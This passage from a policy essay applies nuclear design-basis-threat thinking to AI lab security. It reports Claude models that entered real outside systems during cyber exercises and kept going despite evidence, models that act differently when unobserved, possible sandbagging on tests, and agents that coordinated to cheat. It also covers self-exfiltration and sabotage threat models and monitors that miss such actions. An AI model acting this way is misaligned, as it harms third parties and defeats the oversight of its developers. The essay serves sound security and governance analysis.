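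The draft may also put too many people in the highest level, SenL-5. It would require all equipment and workstations on the company's isolated network to be in the most sensitive rooms, which only SenL-5 staff could enter unescorted. Researchers would therefore need either SenL-5 status or an escort to use the network. Since the company would develop and train its models on that network, SenL-5 could grow to include much of the research staff, and the company would have to watch all of them intensively.

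Thiergart and colleagues call their system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether private vetting can be good enough. Companies might need classified contracts, information from the government, or new legal powers. An employer can interview references and check public records, but it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign agent.

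The nuclear industry could be a model for an intermediate arrangement. Private operators decide who gets unescorted access to American reactors, but federal rules require them to run a screening programme and check criminal histories, and the NRC regulates how they do it. A similar law for AI companies would set a minimum that a company in a hurry to hire could not waive, though it would not give companies access to intelligence files. It would also provide an outside check, whereas under the SL5 draft the company's own security chief or site security manager would accredit its secure rooms, and the company's clearances would replace the government's.

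### The arrest at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI found the device behind a television on September 30. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then installed one, which filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

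OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said that "at this time" it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement is reassuring about the weights, but OpenAI made it only four days after the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating.

The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to the single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on *The Wall Street Journal*, prosecutors said the Saudi government had paid for one-way tickets home for his wife and child, and that a Saudi military official had later rebooked them. His lawyer replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of a visa problem.

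On November 24 a judge agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now". The judge was ruling on bail, and a jury has yet to consider the charge. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

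If the allegations are true, an employee with ordinary access to the building was able to get into a room that was off limits to him and leave a recorder there. The case doesn't yet show that a foreign state placed a spy in a leading AI company, but a DBT that described insiders by what they can do would cover this employee whoever he was working for. Strict controls on the weights would not have protected the alleged target, a conversation between executives, who may discuss research plans and security weaknesses that a thief would find valuable.

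### Where AI differs from a nuclear plant

The nuclear distinction between passive and active insiders works less well when the target is information. A reactor worker who describes the plant to a terrorist has helped with an attack that still has to happen, whereas an AI researcher who describes a secret training method to a competitor has already completed the theft. The passive insider may therefore be the main adversary for research ideas, and cameras and two-person rules are least likely to catch this kind of insider.

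Research staff also need broader access than most reactor workers. A plant can keep maintenance workers out of its vital areas without much harm to their work, but researchers often need to examine a model closely, retrain it and compare results with other teams. Most of them can do this without being able to copy the weights, so a company can restrict copying much more tightly than use. It has fewer good options for protecting ideas, because compartmentalizing information gets in the way of research.

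The other major difference is that an employee who copies a model leaves nothing missing. Nuclear operators can count and weigh their material, although the unexplained losses Bunn and Sagan describe show that this doesn't always reveal a theft in time. An AI company has to find the theft in its records of who used which system, and a skilled insider may know how to avoid or alter those records. To make stolen material less useful, the United States has urged other countries to ship highly enriched uranium and plutonium in forms that need chemical processing before use in a bomb. Encrypting stored weights gives similar protection, but only until an insider obtains the key.

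Safeguards that work without anyone identifying the disloyal employee are therefore especially valuable for AI. The SL5 draft's hardware limit on outgoing data is one example because it would slow down a trusted administrator as much as an outside hacker. But the people who prepare and carry the encrypted media for larger transfers could bypass the limit. They are a much smaller group than the research staff, so a company could vet them thoroughly, pair them unpredictably and require a third person's approval for each transfer.

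## Describing the model as a possible adversary

AI companies also give their own models access to internal systems. In April 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model for research, model training and security work, sometimes without a person closely following each step. A model in that position can do some of the same damage as a disloyal employee, so a DBT for AI would need to describe the model, as well as staff, as a possible adversary.

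### The model in standards and risk reports

Thiergart and colleagues warn in the draft SL5 standard that "misaligned or compromised AI models" may try to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves, and call this "a distinct form of insider threat". A compromised model is one that someone has tampered with, for example by planting material in its training data. It could serve a foreign state much as a recruited employee would.

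Although the draft leaves specific measures against such models for later versions, Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against them overlap substantially with those against states. This is convincing for self-exfiltration, because the hardware limit on outgoing data would slow down a model as much as a thief. The draft would also confine experiments run by AI models to environments separate from the systems that hold the weights. The overlap is smaller for sabotage. Walls and vetting keep outsiders such as foreign agents away from the research, but the company's models do that research, and the company asks them to change its code every day.

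*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, applies the same idea to US government agencies and their contractors. It breaks insider risk into two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security. Models increasingly have that access, since the US military now runs them on classified networks. In research settings, models have also leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy their own weights, although Pistillo and colleagues caution that they may not behave the same way in real use.

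American definitions of insider risk cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency could apply them to a model without settling whether it intends anything. The IAEA's definition would be harder to apply because it requires malice. But most of the American rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* points out a similar gap in guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The updated guidance doesn't yet cover the risk from AI systems themselves.

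Agencies could easily change a definition, but they would also need something to replace the interviews and background checks they use for people. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing each model under the conditions in which an agency plans to use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls in case both fail. They also want agencies to specify in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke a model's access.

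Anthropic describes the threat from its own models in risk reports published under its safety framework. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that April. The threat is that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. This excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people, but includes harmful side effects of a misaligned action, even if the model did not intend them.

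The report examines six routes to harm. A model could do poor work across safety research, or undermine particular safety projects. It could hide flaws in code to help later misaligned models, or corrupt the data used to train them. It could exfiltrate itself, or keep running without permission on the company's machines. Only self-exfiltration necessarily takes the weights outside the company.

Anthropic separately estimates how likely a model is to attempt such harm and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite safeguards. In April it rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the rating had risen to "low", as a security blog noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

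Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about. But it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if they do, so its low risk rating depends heavily on the models not being that kind of adversary. A DBT would require the company to assume the adversary exists and show that its defences would work.

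Other safety frameworks are less specific about the model as an attacker. Meta's, for example, starts from possible harms, including loss of control. A developer that does describe the adversary is describing its own product and judging its own defences, an arrangement the nuclear system is designed to avoid.

### What a control designer would learn

The designer of a control protocol has to assume some kind of scheming model. Without a common description of that model, two companies could each report that their protocol works while assuming very different opponents. A threat statement would specify at least six things.

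| Element | What the statement would settle | Closest public wording |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Whether the model pursues a harmful aim consistently or only in rare situations | Anthropic assesses pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately |
| Abilities | How well it can do technical work, keep secrets and avoid errors | Anthropic considers strong covert abilities unlikely in its models |
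| Access | Which systems it can use and whether it can change permissions | Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely but did not let it manage access controls |
| Knowledge | What it knows about the organisation and its safeguards | Pistillo and colleagues include "special understanding" of an organisation in an insider's access |
| Coordination | Whether copies of the model, or different models, act together | Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview had limited opportunity for collusion |
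| Failure | Which outcomes the protocol has to prevent | Anthropic lists six routes to harm |

The model's access should be the easiest part to describe, because the company decides it. But limiting access protects a company only if it is willing to do without some of the model's work. Anthropic acknowledged in April that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions the company was worried about, and that the company could not rule out any of the six routes based on access limits alone.

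Failure is harder to define. A protocol either stops a model from copying its weights or doesn't, but slightly poor safety research causes harm gradually, perhaps without any single act that a reviewer would call an attack. The statement would have to specify how much of this harm the company could tolerate. Anthropic gives priority to harm on the scale of a 50 percent or greater proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. That threshold shows how serious the harm would have to be, but nobody can measure such an increase well enough to decide whether a protocol passes.

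Google DeepMind's July 2026 roadmap assumes a deliberately conservative AI adversary.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Much of the public evidence about misbehaving models comes from simulations. For example, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated high-stakes tasks in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. In 2026, developers also had to explain attacks on real systems.

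In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave the model a fictional target and the task of retrieving a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

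Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it concluded in its reasoning that the systems were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

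Anthropic first reported three of these incidents on July 30 and described them as closer to operational failures. The models' written reasoning had regularly called the internet a simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. It later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing its task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

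Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the attacks, no coordination between copies and no goals beyond the assigned exercise, so these models were not scheming by the usual definition. They still did what a DBT for AI is meant to prevent, and a description limited to scheming models would leave out the best-documented real attacks by Claude models.

The assessment is unusually candid, but Anthropic was investigating its own products. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and additional transcripts.

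The models reached the internet because of the configuration error, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Isolation would not have helped in a separate case mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

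A threat statement also cannot assume that models always act alone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of that name, describes groups of OpenAI agents that coordinated in mid-2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The account is second-hand, and all three writers are committed advocates of the view that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But if it is broadly right, copies of a model have already coordinated outside simulations.

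### How well the insider comparison works

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. This fairly describes the damage, since losing a database does the same harm whether a model or a person deleted it. It is less helpful for choosing defences, because a company can know some things about a model that it could never know about an employee, and vice versa.

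A developer can test a model on thousands of tasks before giving it any access, and the results apply to every copy. The developer can also set the model's permissions separately for each job. An employer, by contrast, has to guess at an applicant's ability to break into computers and can't easily make someone forget what they learned in their last position. But a model could deliberately perform badly on the tests, so a low score is less reliable evidence of its abilities than a high one.

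Two copies of a model have the same weights, so whatever makes one misbehave may well affect the other, a problem with no close human equivalent. A two-person rule therefore gives much less protection if one copy approves another's work.

However, copies of a model don't always behave identically. The internal research model stopped its attack in the real incident, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. A single good result may be luck, and a company that runs a model many thousands of times should expect some of its rarer behaviour.

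A model has no debts or former employers to check, but its developer can investigate it in ways that no security officer can investigate a suspected spy. Anthropic went through the training data, replayed moments from the incidents with some of the evidence altered, and examined activity inside the models. But it could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and its examination of the model's internal activity only "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state.

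Testing is also less informative if a model behaves differently when tested. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models across similar tests. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the improvement means for real systems. People also behave better in interviews than at work, but an employer can watch them for years before promoting them, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

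There is also little reason to expect fair treatment or the prospect of prison to influence a model the way they influence employees. However, a company that discovers a problem with a model can withdraw it from every task at once.

The largest gap is in the historical record. Bunn and Sagan could draw on decades of thefts and sabotage by people, but for models there are only simulations and a few recent incidents, mostly from cybersecurity tests. An absence of incidents would be weak evidence that a model is safe because, as Anthropic acknowledged in April, a misaligned model could in principle avoid acting until it was unlikely to be caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for its models up to Opus 4.6, but it gave those models' good record less weight in judging Mythos Preview because the new model was much more capable.

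### Whether to assume the worst

One reason to assume a model is hostile is that its intentions are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for determining whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. The IAEA urges caution about dismissing a highly capable adversary whose intentions are poorly understood, and a leading AI model seems to fit that description.

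In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Someone who holds both views has good reason to want safeguards against a model worse aligned than any now in use.

One objection is that planning for an imaginary adversary can take effort away from real problems. No protocol could control a model with unlimited abilities and perfect coordination, so describing the adversary that way would not help a designer. Strict controls would also slow the research that companies use models for, possibly including safety research.

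Subramani (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, estimates about a 90 percent chance that current systems try to do what their developers and users reasonably intend on the vast majority of inputs. If this continues, the main danger could come from rare lapses, and a company that prepared only for constantly hostile models might miss them. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied in the same discussion that models with consistently harmful goals account for most of the risk, though rare lapses make such models more likely to appear.

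The four incidents look more like Subramani's lapses, since the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. The incidents also show that preparing for sabotage does not automatically cover recklessness. Anthropic tested its monitors on them and found that new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which review a model's work afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried Anthropic most.

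A design basis threat can assume that a model has hostile goals without assuming that its abilities are unlimited. Tests give imperfect evidence of what a model can do, but the evidence of what it would choose to do is weaker. It is therefore reasonable to be more pessimistic about a model's goals than about its abilities, provided that someone keeps measuring the abilities.

METR's review of Anthropic's August report shows why that measurement matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the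 public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their finding is still uncomfortable for Anthropic, since it means the company was safe mostly because the possible attacker was weak.

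That weakness may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after a more extensive investigation, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. A regulator's description of the model based on July's tests could be out of date before the company finished building the defences.

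## Turning the adversary into security requirements

Engineers need more than a description of the adversary to know what to build. A regulator can write a prescriptive rule, which lists the measures a company must install, such as a fence of a certain height. It can also write a performance-based rule, which sets a result the company must achieve, such as keeping the adversary out of the building, and lets the company choose the method.

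The choice between prescriptive and performance-based rules affects who needs to read the DBT. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator works out which measures would stop the adversary, and the company can follow the list without knowing who the adversary is. Under a performance-based rule, the company works out the measures itself, so it needs the DBT's description of the adversary, and the regulator needs staff who can tell whether the company's reasoning is sound.

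### Measures or results

American reactor security is mainly performance-based. An operator must provide "high assurance" of protection, and must always be able to detect, assess, intercept and defeat attackers up to the strength of the DBT. Each operator writes a security plan for its own site, which the NRC reviews and approves. The plans all address the same adversary, but the defenses can differ by site. A plant on an open plain might rely on seeing attackers early, while one beside a river must be defended against attackers arriving by boat.

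There is no published numerical standard for "high assurance", such as winning 19 out of 20 mock attacks, so the operator and the inspector have to judge each plan against the DBT. The NRC's rules also include some prescriptive requirements, such as a minimum number of armed responders, though the agency has proposed dropping that minimum.

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electric grid, government contractors, cloud services, health records and payment cards. Most of these regimes mix prescriptive and performance-based rules. Some are also "risk-informed", meaning that organisations facing greater risks must do more.

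The rules for payment cards are detailed because banks and shops handle much the same data in much the same way, but a company can use a different measure if it shows that the measure achieves the same objective. Chemical sites vary far more, so the government gave them 18 performance standards. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. A rule requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling the building's doors would work better.

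Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and enforce than flexible ones. A security manager told researchers that the rules for classified contracts were simple to follow because they were unambiguous. But a common complaint is that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure. Flexible rules let a company respond to new threats and spend its money where it helps most, but they also let it spend too little. Someone then has to review each company's plan, and reviewers may disagree about what is sufficient.

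Flexible rules suit AI in some ways. There are few leading developers, so a regulator could study each one closely, and the technology changes too fast for a fixed list of measures to stay useful for long. Mitch and colleagues report that the government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites. But a performance-based rule works only if someone can tell whether the defence achieves the required result, and that is hard when the attackers are intelligence services whose best operations stay secret. A developer's plan to stop them might look convincing and still fail. A short list of compulsory measures would at least protect against ordinary negligence while experts argued about the rest.

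### Four elements of a working regime

Requirements are only one of four elements that Mitch and colleagues found in the regimes they studied. The others are an organisation with the authority and staff to run the regime, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When one element was weak, companies were less likely to comply.

For years, the industry body that ran the electric grid's security standards had no authority to enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. Congress gave it the power to penalise offenders in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the same law that made the NRC revise its DBTs. The health department has had authority but too few people. Its rules on medical records cover more than a million organisations, yet its investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60. The government can no longer enforce the chemical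 security programme because the law behind it expired in 2023.

The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI, because AI developers mostly assess themselves. The Department of Defense once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and the department now requires many contractors to have an outside assessment. The health department found similar problems when it began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves. Outside checks can also fail. Researchers tested the scanning tools used to certify payment-card security and found that some missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

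Enforcement can mean fines, bad publicity, or the loss of a licence or contract. Regulators seldom resort to these penalties and usually give a company time to fix the problem, but the threat still matters. The NRC's threat is unusually strong because nobody can run a reactor without its licence, while an AI developer has no equivalent licence to lose.

Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on actual security to say which regime protects best, so their comparisons rely mostly on evidence of whether companies followed the rules. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

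### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues outline three compliance regimes for AI developers, plus a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation.

| Option | Who sets the requirements | Who must meet them | Main sanction | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A regulator in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Every developer of high-risk models | Fines and suspended operations | High |
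| Authorisation for federal use | The White House budget office and the government's cloud security programme | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Loss of authorisation | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | Developers that join | Loss of certification and bad publicity | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | Nobody | None | Low |

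The ratings for burden on industry are in almost exactly the reverse order, with the heaviest burden under the first option. Mitch and colleagues argue that strict rules make sense if AI could cause a catastrophe and that lighter ones may be enough if it could not, so they don't recommend one option for everyone.

Government-enforced standards would come closest to a DBT. Every covered developer would have to adopt prescribed baseline measures, roughly at SL3. Developers of the riskiest models would also have to meet performance standards, roughly at SL3 to SL4. One sample standard would require them to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing, copying or tampering with model weights. Government teams would stage attacks to test the defences, and developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for critical violations might start at $10 million and grow by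 $5 million a day, capped at perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. The regulator could also halt a model's training.

The sample standard names an adversary but doesn't specify how many people would attack, how long they would have, or whether an insider would help them. A company could meet it by assuming the attacker is a fairly weak state. RAND's more detailed OC4 category would leave much less room for interpretation.

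The illustrative plan would sort models by the computing used to train them. The highest tier would start above 10^26 operations, and models below 10^23 would need only registration, baseline measures and a self-certification. A regulator can estimate training compute early and check the estimate against the developer's hardware. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of performance, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. The plan would let a board change the thresholds, which it would need to do often.

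The second option would use the government's power as a customer. Its main weakness is that a developer could escape the rules by giving up federal work, which limits how strict the rules can be. The existing cloud programme on which it would build also has a gap. Agencies can already use leading models through approved cloud services, but the developers don't have to apply the full set of controls to the internal systems where they build those models. A thief could steal the weights from those systems instead.

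An industry consortium would know the technology best, but it would have to punish its own members. The payment-card and electricity regimes both ended up relying on powers that came from the government. Under the fourth option, the government would share intelligence with AI companies and give them access to its security testing and staff vetting. Willing companies could get that help without waiting for Congress.

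### What companies require of themselves

No regulator chooses the adversary that developers must defend against, so developers choose their own in their safety frameworks. Mitch and colleagues found that these frameworks draw on a mix of standards and differ on when a model needs more security and what that security should include.

| Framework | Adversary named | Adversary excluded | Capability that triggers it | Who checks |
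|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard (May 2025) | Non-state attackers | Sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state | Significant help with weapons for people with basic technical training, or automating an entry-level researcher's job | The company |
| Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry (July 2026) | Top-tier states, and insiders with the highest access | Companies and states bound by a credible safety regime | Fully automating research, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | The company, with outside review of some risk reports |
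| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The attackers matching RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4 | Attackers above the chosen level | SL2 for serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for accelerating AI research, SL4 for automating it | The company |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No ranked attacker | None stated | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The company, through an internal advisory group |

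Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to compare with a DBT because it uses RAND's scale. Its choice of levels is debatable because SL2, which is meant to stop only a lone professional, seems weak protection for a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

OpenAI's framework is harder to assess because it requires a "High" standard of security without saying how strong an attacker that standard should stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI for requiring extra safeguards for models with "Critical" abilities while they are still in development, even if the company never releases them, but finds the details vague or missing. The essay recommends that companies protect their riskiest internal models against at least an OC4 attacker.

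Other developers have set their own limits. In its 2025 framework, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, aimed to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Meta's framework that year promised protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That condition is like the NRC's "reasonably" test, except that the company applying it also pays for the security.

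Safety frameworks often involve two easily confused adversaries. One is the person a model might help, such as a science graduate trying to make a weapon, and the other is the thief who might steal the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the first one implicit when they test for misuse. It proposes that they specify the person's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins, as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. It would be good to specify the thief in advance too, because a company that does so only after building its defences may be tempted to describe one it can stop.

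### How Anthropic narrowed ASL-3

Anthropic's treatment of insiders is the clearest public case of a company changing the adversary it must defeat. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 security had to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 had to protect weights from non-state attackers, and ASL-4 would protect them from states, though Anthropic had not yet said what measures that would involve.

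Before May 14, 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3, meaning skilled employees working for or under pressure from a foreign government. That day it amended a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and also "sophisticated insiders", whoever they worked for, and called this a minor revision. Eight days later it announced it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, though it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

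The next day, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). By his reading, ASL-3 no longer had to stop employees with any access to systems that process the weights from stealing them. Anthropic had not explained which systems it meant or how many employees could reach them, so he doubted that the change was small.

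In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first concerned weapons. Anthropic had created ASL-3 because large numbers of people might use a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's refusals, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees might be able to steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

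This argument may be right that a jailbreak is more likely than theft, but theft could be much worse, because Anthropic can't recall stolen weights, whereas it can try to block a jailbreak. The small number of employees capable of stealing the weights is a stronger argument, although it would take only one of them to do it.

Anthropic's second reason was that the main danger from a model that could automate an entry-level AI researcher's work was that it might sabotage the company from inside, which generally wouldn't require anyone to steal its weights. This is a reason to monitor the model, but it doesn't make the model less attractive to steal.

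Before excluding these employees, Anthropic had announced plans in October 2024 for an insider threat programme, approval by several people before anyone could access the weights, and decoy weights to catch intruders. It also planned to have outside experts simulate attacks by insiders. The exclusion means that Anthropic could meet ASL-3 even if a sophisticated insider could defeat all these measures.

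A nuclear regulator could also put some insiders beyond the DBT, but the state would then be mainly responsible for stopping them. Nobody took over responsibility for the insiders Anthropic excluded. The timing also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic had reassessed the threat or found the old standard too difficult to meet. GAO had the same concern about the weapons the NRC's analysts dropped after meeting the nuclear industry.

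According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company began the model's limited release. Using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but an outsider who can use a contractor's access may not need a disloyal employee.

### From commitment to recommendation

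Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Stopping state attackers is now mostly in the industry-wide category.

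Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research. Anthropic says it can't commit to this alone. On its own, it plans to address the weapons risk by applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research projects and monitoring of all critical AI development, including the behaviour of human and AI insiders.

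Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped to improve its safeguards while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic also says it had recognised that some safeguards, such as making its models highly robust against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve.

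The argument has some force about theft. A state that wants a powerful model will probably go after whichever good one is easiest to steal, so guarding one company's weights perfectly may send the thief to another. But this depends on the models being about equally good. If one company is well ahead, only its own security can protect that lead. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development if necessary until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

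The recommendations cover insiders much more fully than ASL-3 did. For models that can automate research, a developer should show that even malicious employees "with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This insider threat is more demanding than any in the public American nuclear rule, and harder to plan for, because a chief executive can usually overrule the people who run the security programme.

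The recommended security level may also be too low. Anthropic says that a user or thief backed by a top-tier state should not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that this would probably require about SL4. But RAND designed SL4 to stop most standard operations by leading states, not their top-priority ones. A state might well make a model that could automate research a top-priority target, in which case the appropriate level would be SL5.

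The policy also leaves out some attackers because of who they are. Companies and states bound by a credible safety regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights", on the theory that a thief who has to follow the same rules is less dangerous. This may be true, but a government could leave the regime after stealing the model. Judging attackers by their abilities, as the NRC does, would avoid this problem.

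Outside review has improved under the new policy. Anthropic must get a full external review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything. But they assess the company's argument about risk and don't attack its systems to test the defences. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy usually make the final decision.

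A recent delay shows how much depends on that judgment. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its latest model for at least six weeks. *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company was delaying training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quoted chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The decision is evidence that a company will sometimes accept a delay that no regulator has imposed, but it also leaves Anthropic to decide when its progress is satisfactory.

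### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer than American state law to requiring developers to defend against a defined adversary. Developers of the most powerful models who sign its safety and security chapter must set a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers their defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and will soon be able to do.

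The code therefore sets a minimum and leaves the rest to the developer. It does not name states, so a developer has to include them only if it expects them to attack. It also does not specify how capable an insider the developer must plan for. Anthropic, which signed the code, could perhaps satisfy it while excluding the most sophisticated insiders, as long as it planned for other insiders.

The code also treats the model as a possible insider, which the American definitions of insider risk do not clearly do. Its section on insider threats covers models that exfiltrate themselves or carry out sabotage, and it suggests measures such as running models in isolated environments. The code combines prescriptive and performance-based rules, much as payment-card companies do. It lists particular measures, but a developer can replace them with others that achieve the same objectives. It also exempts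 a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

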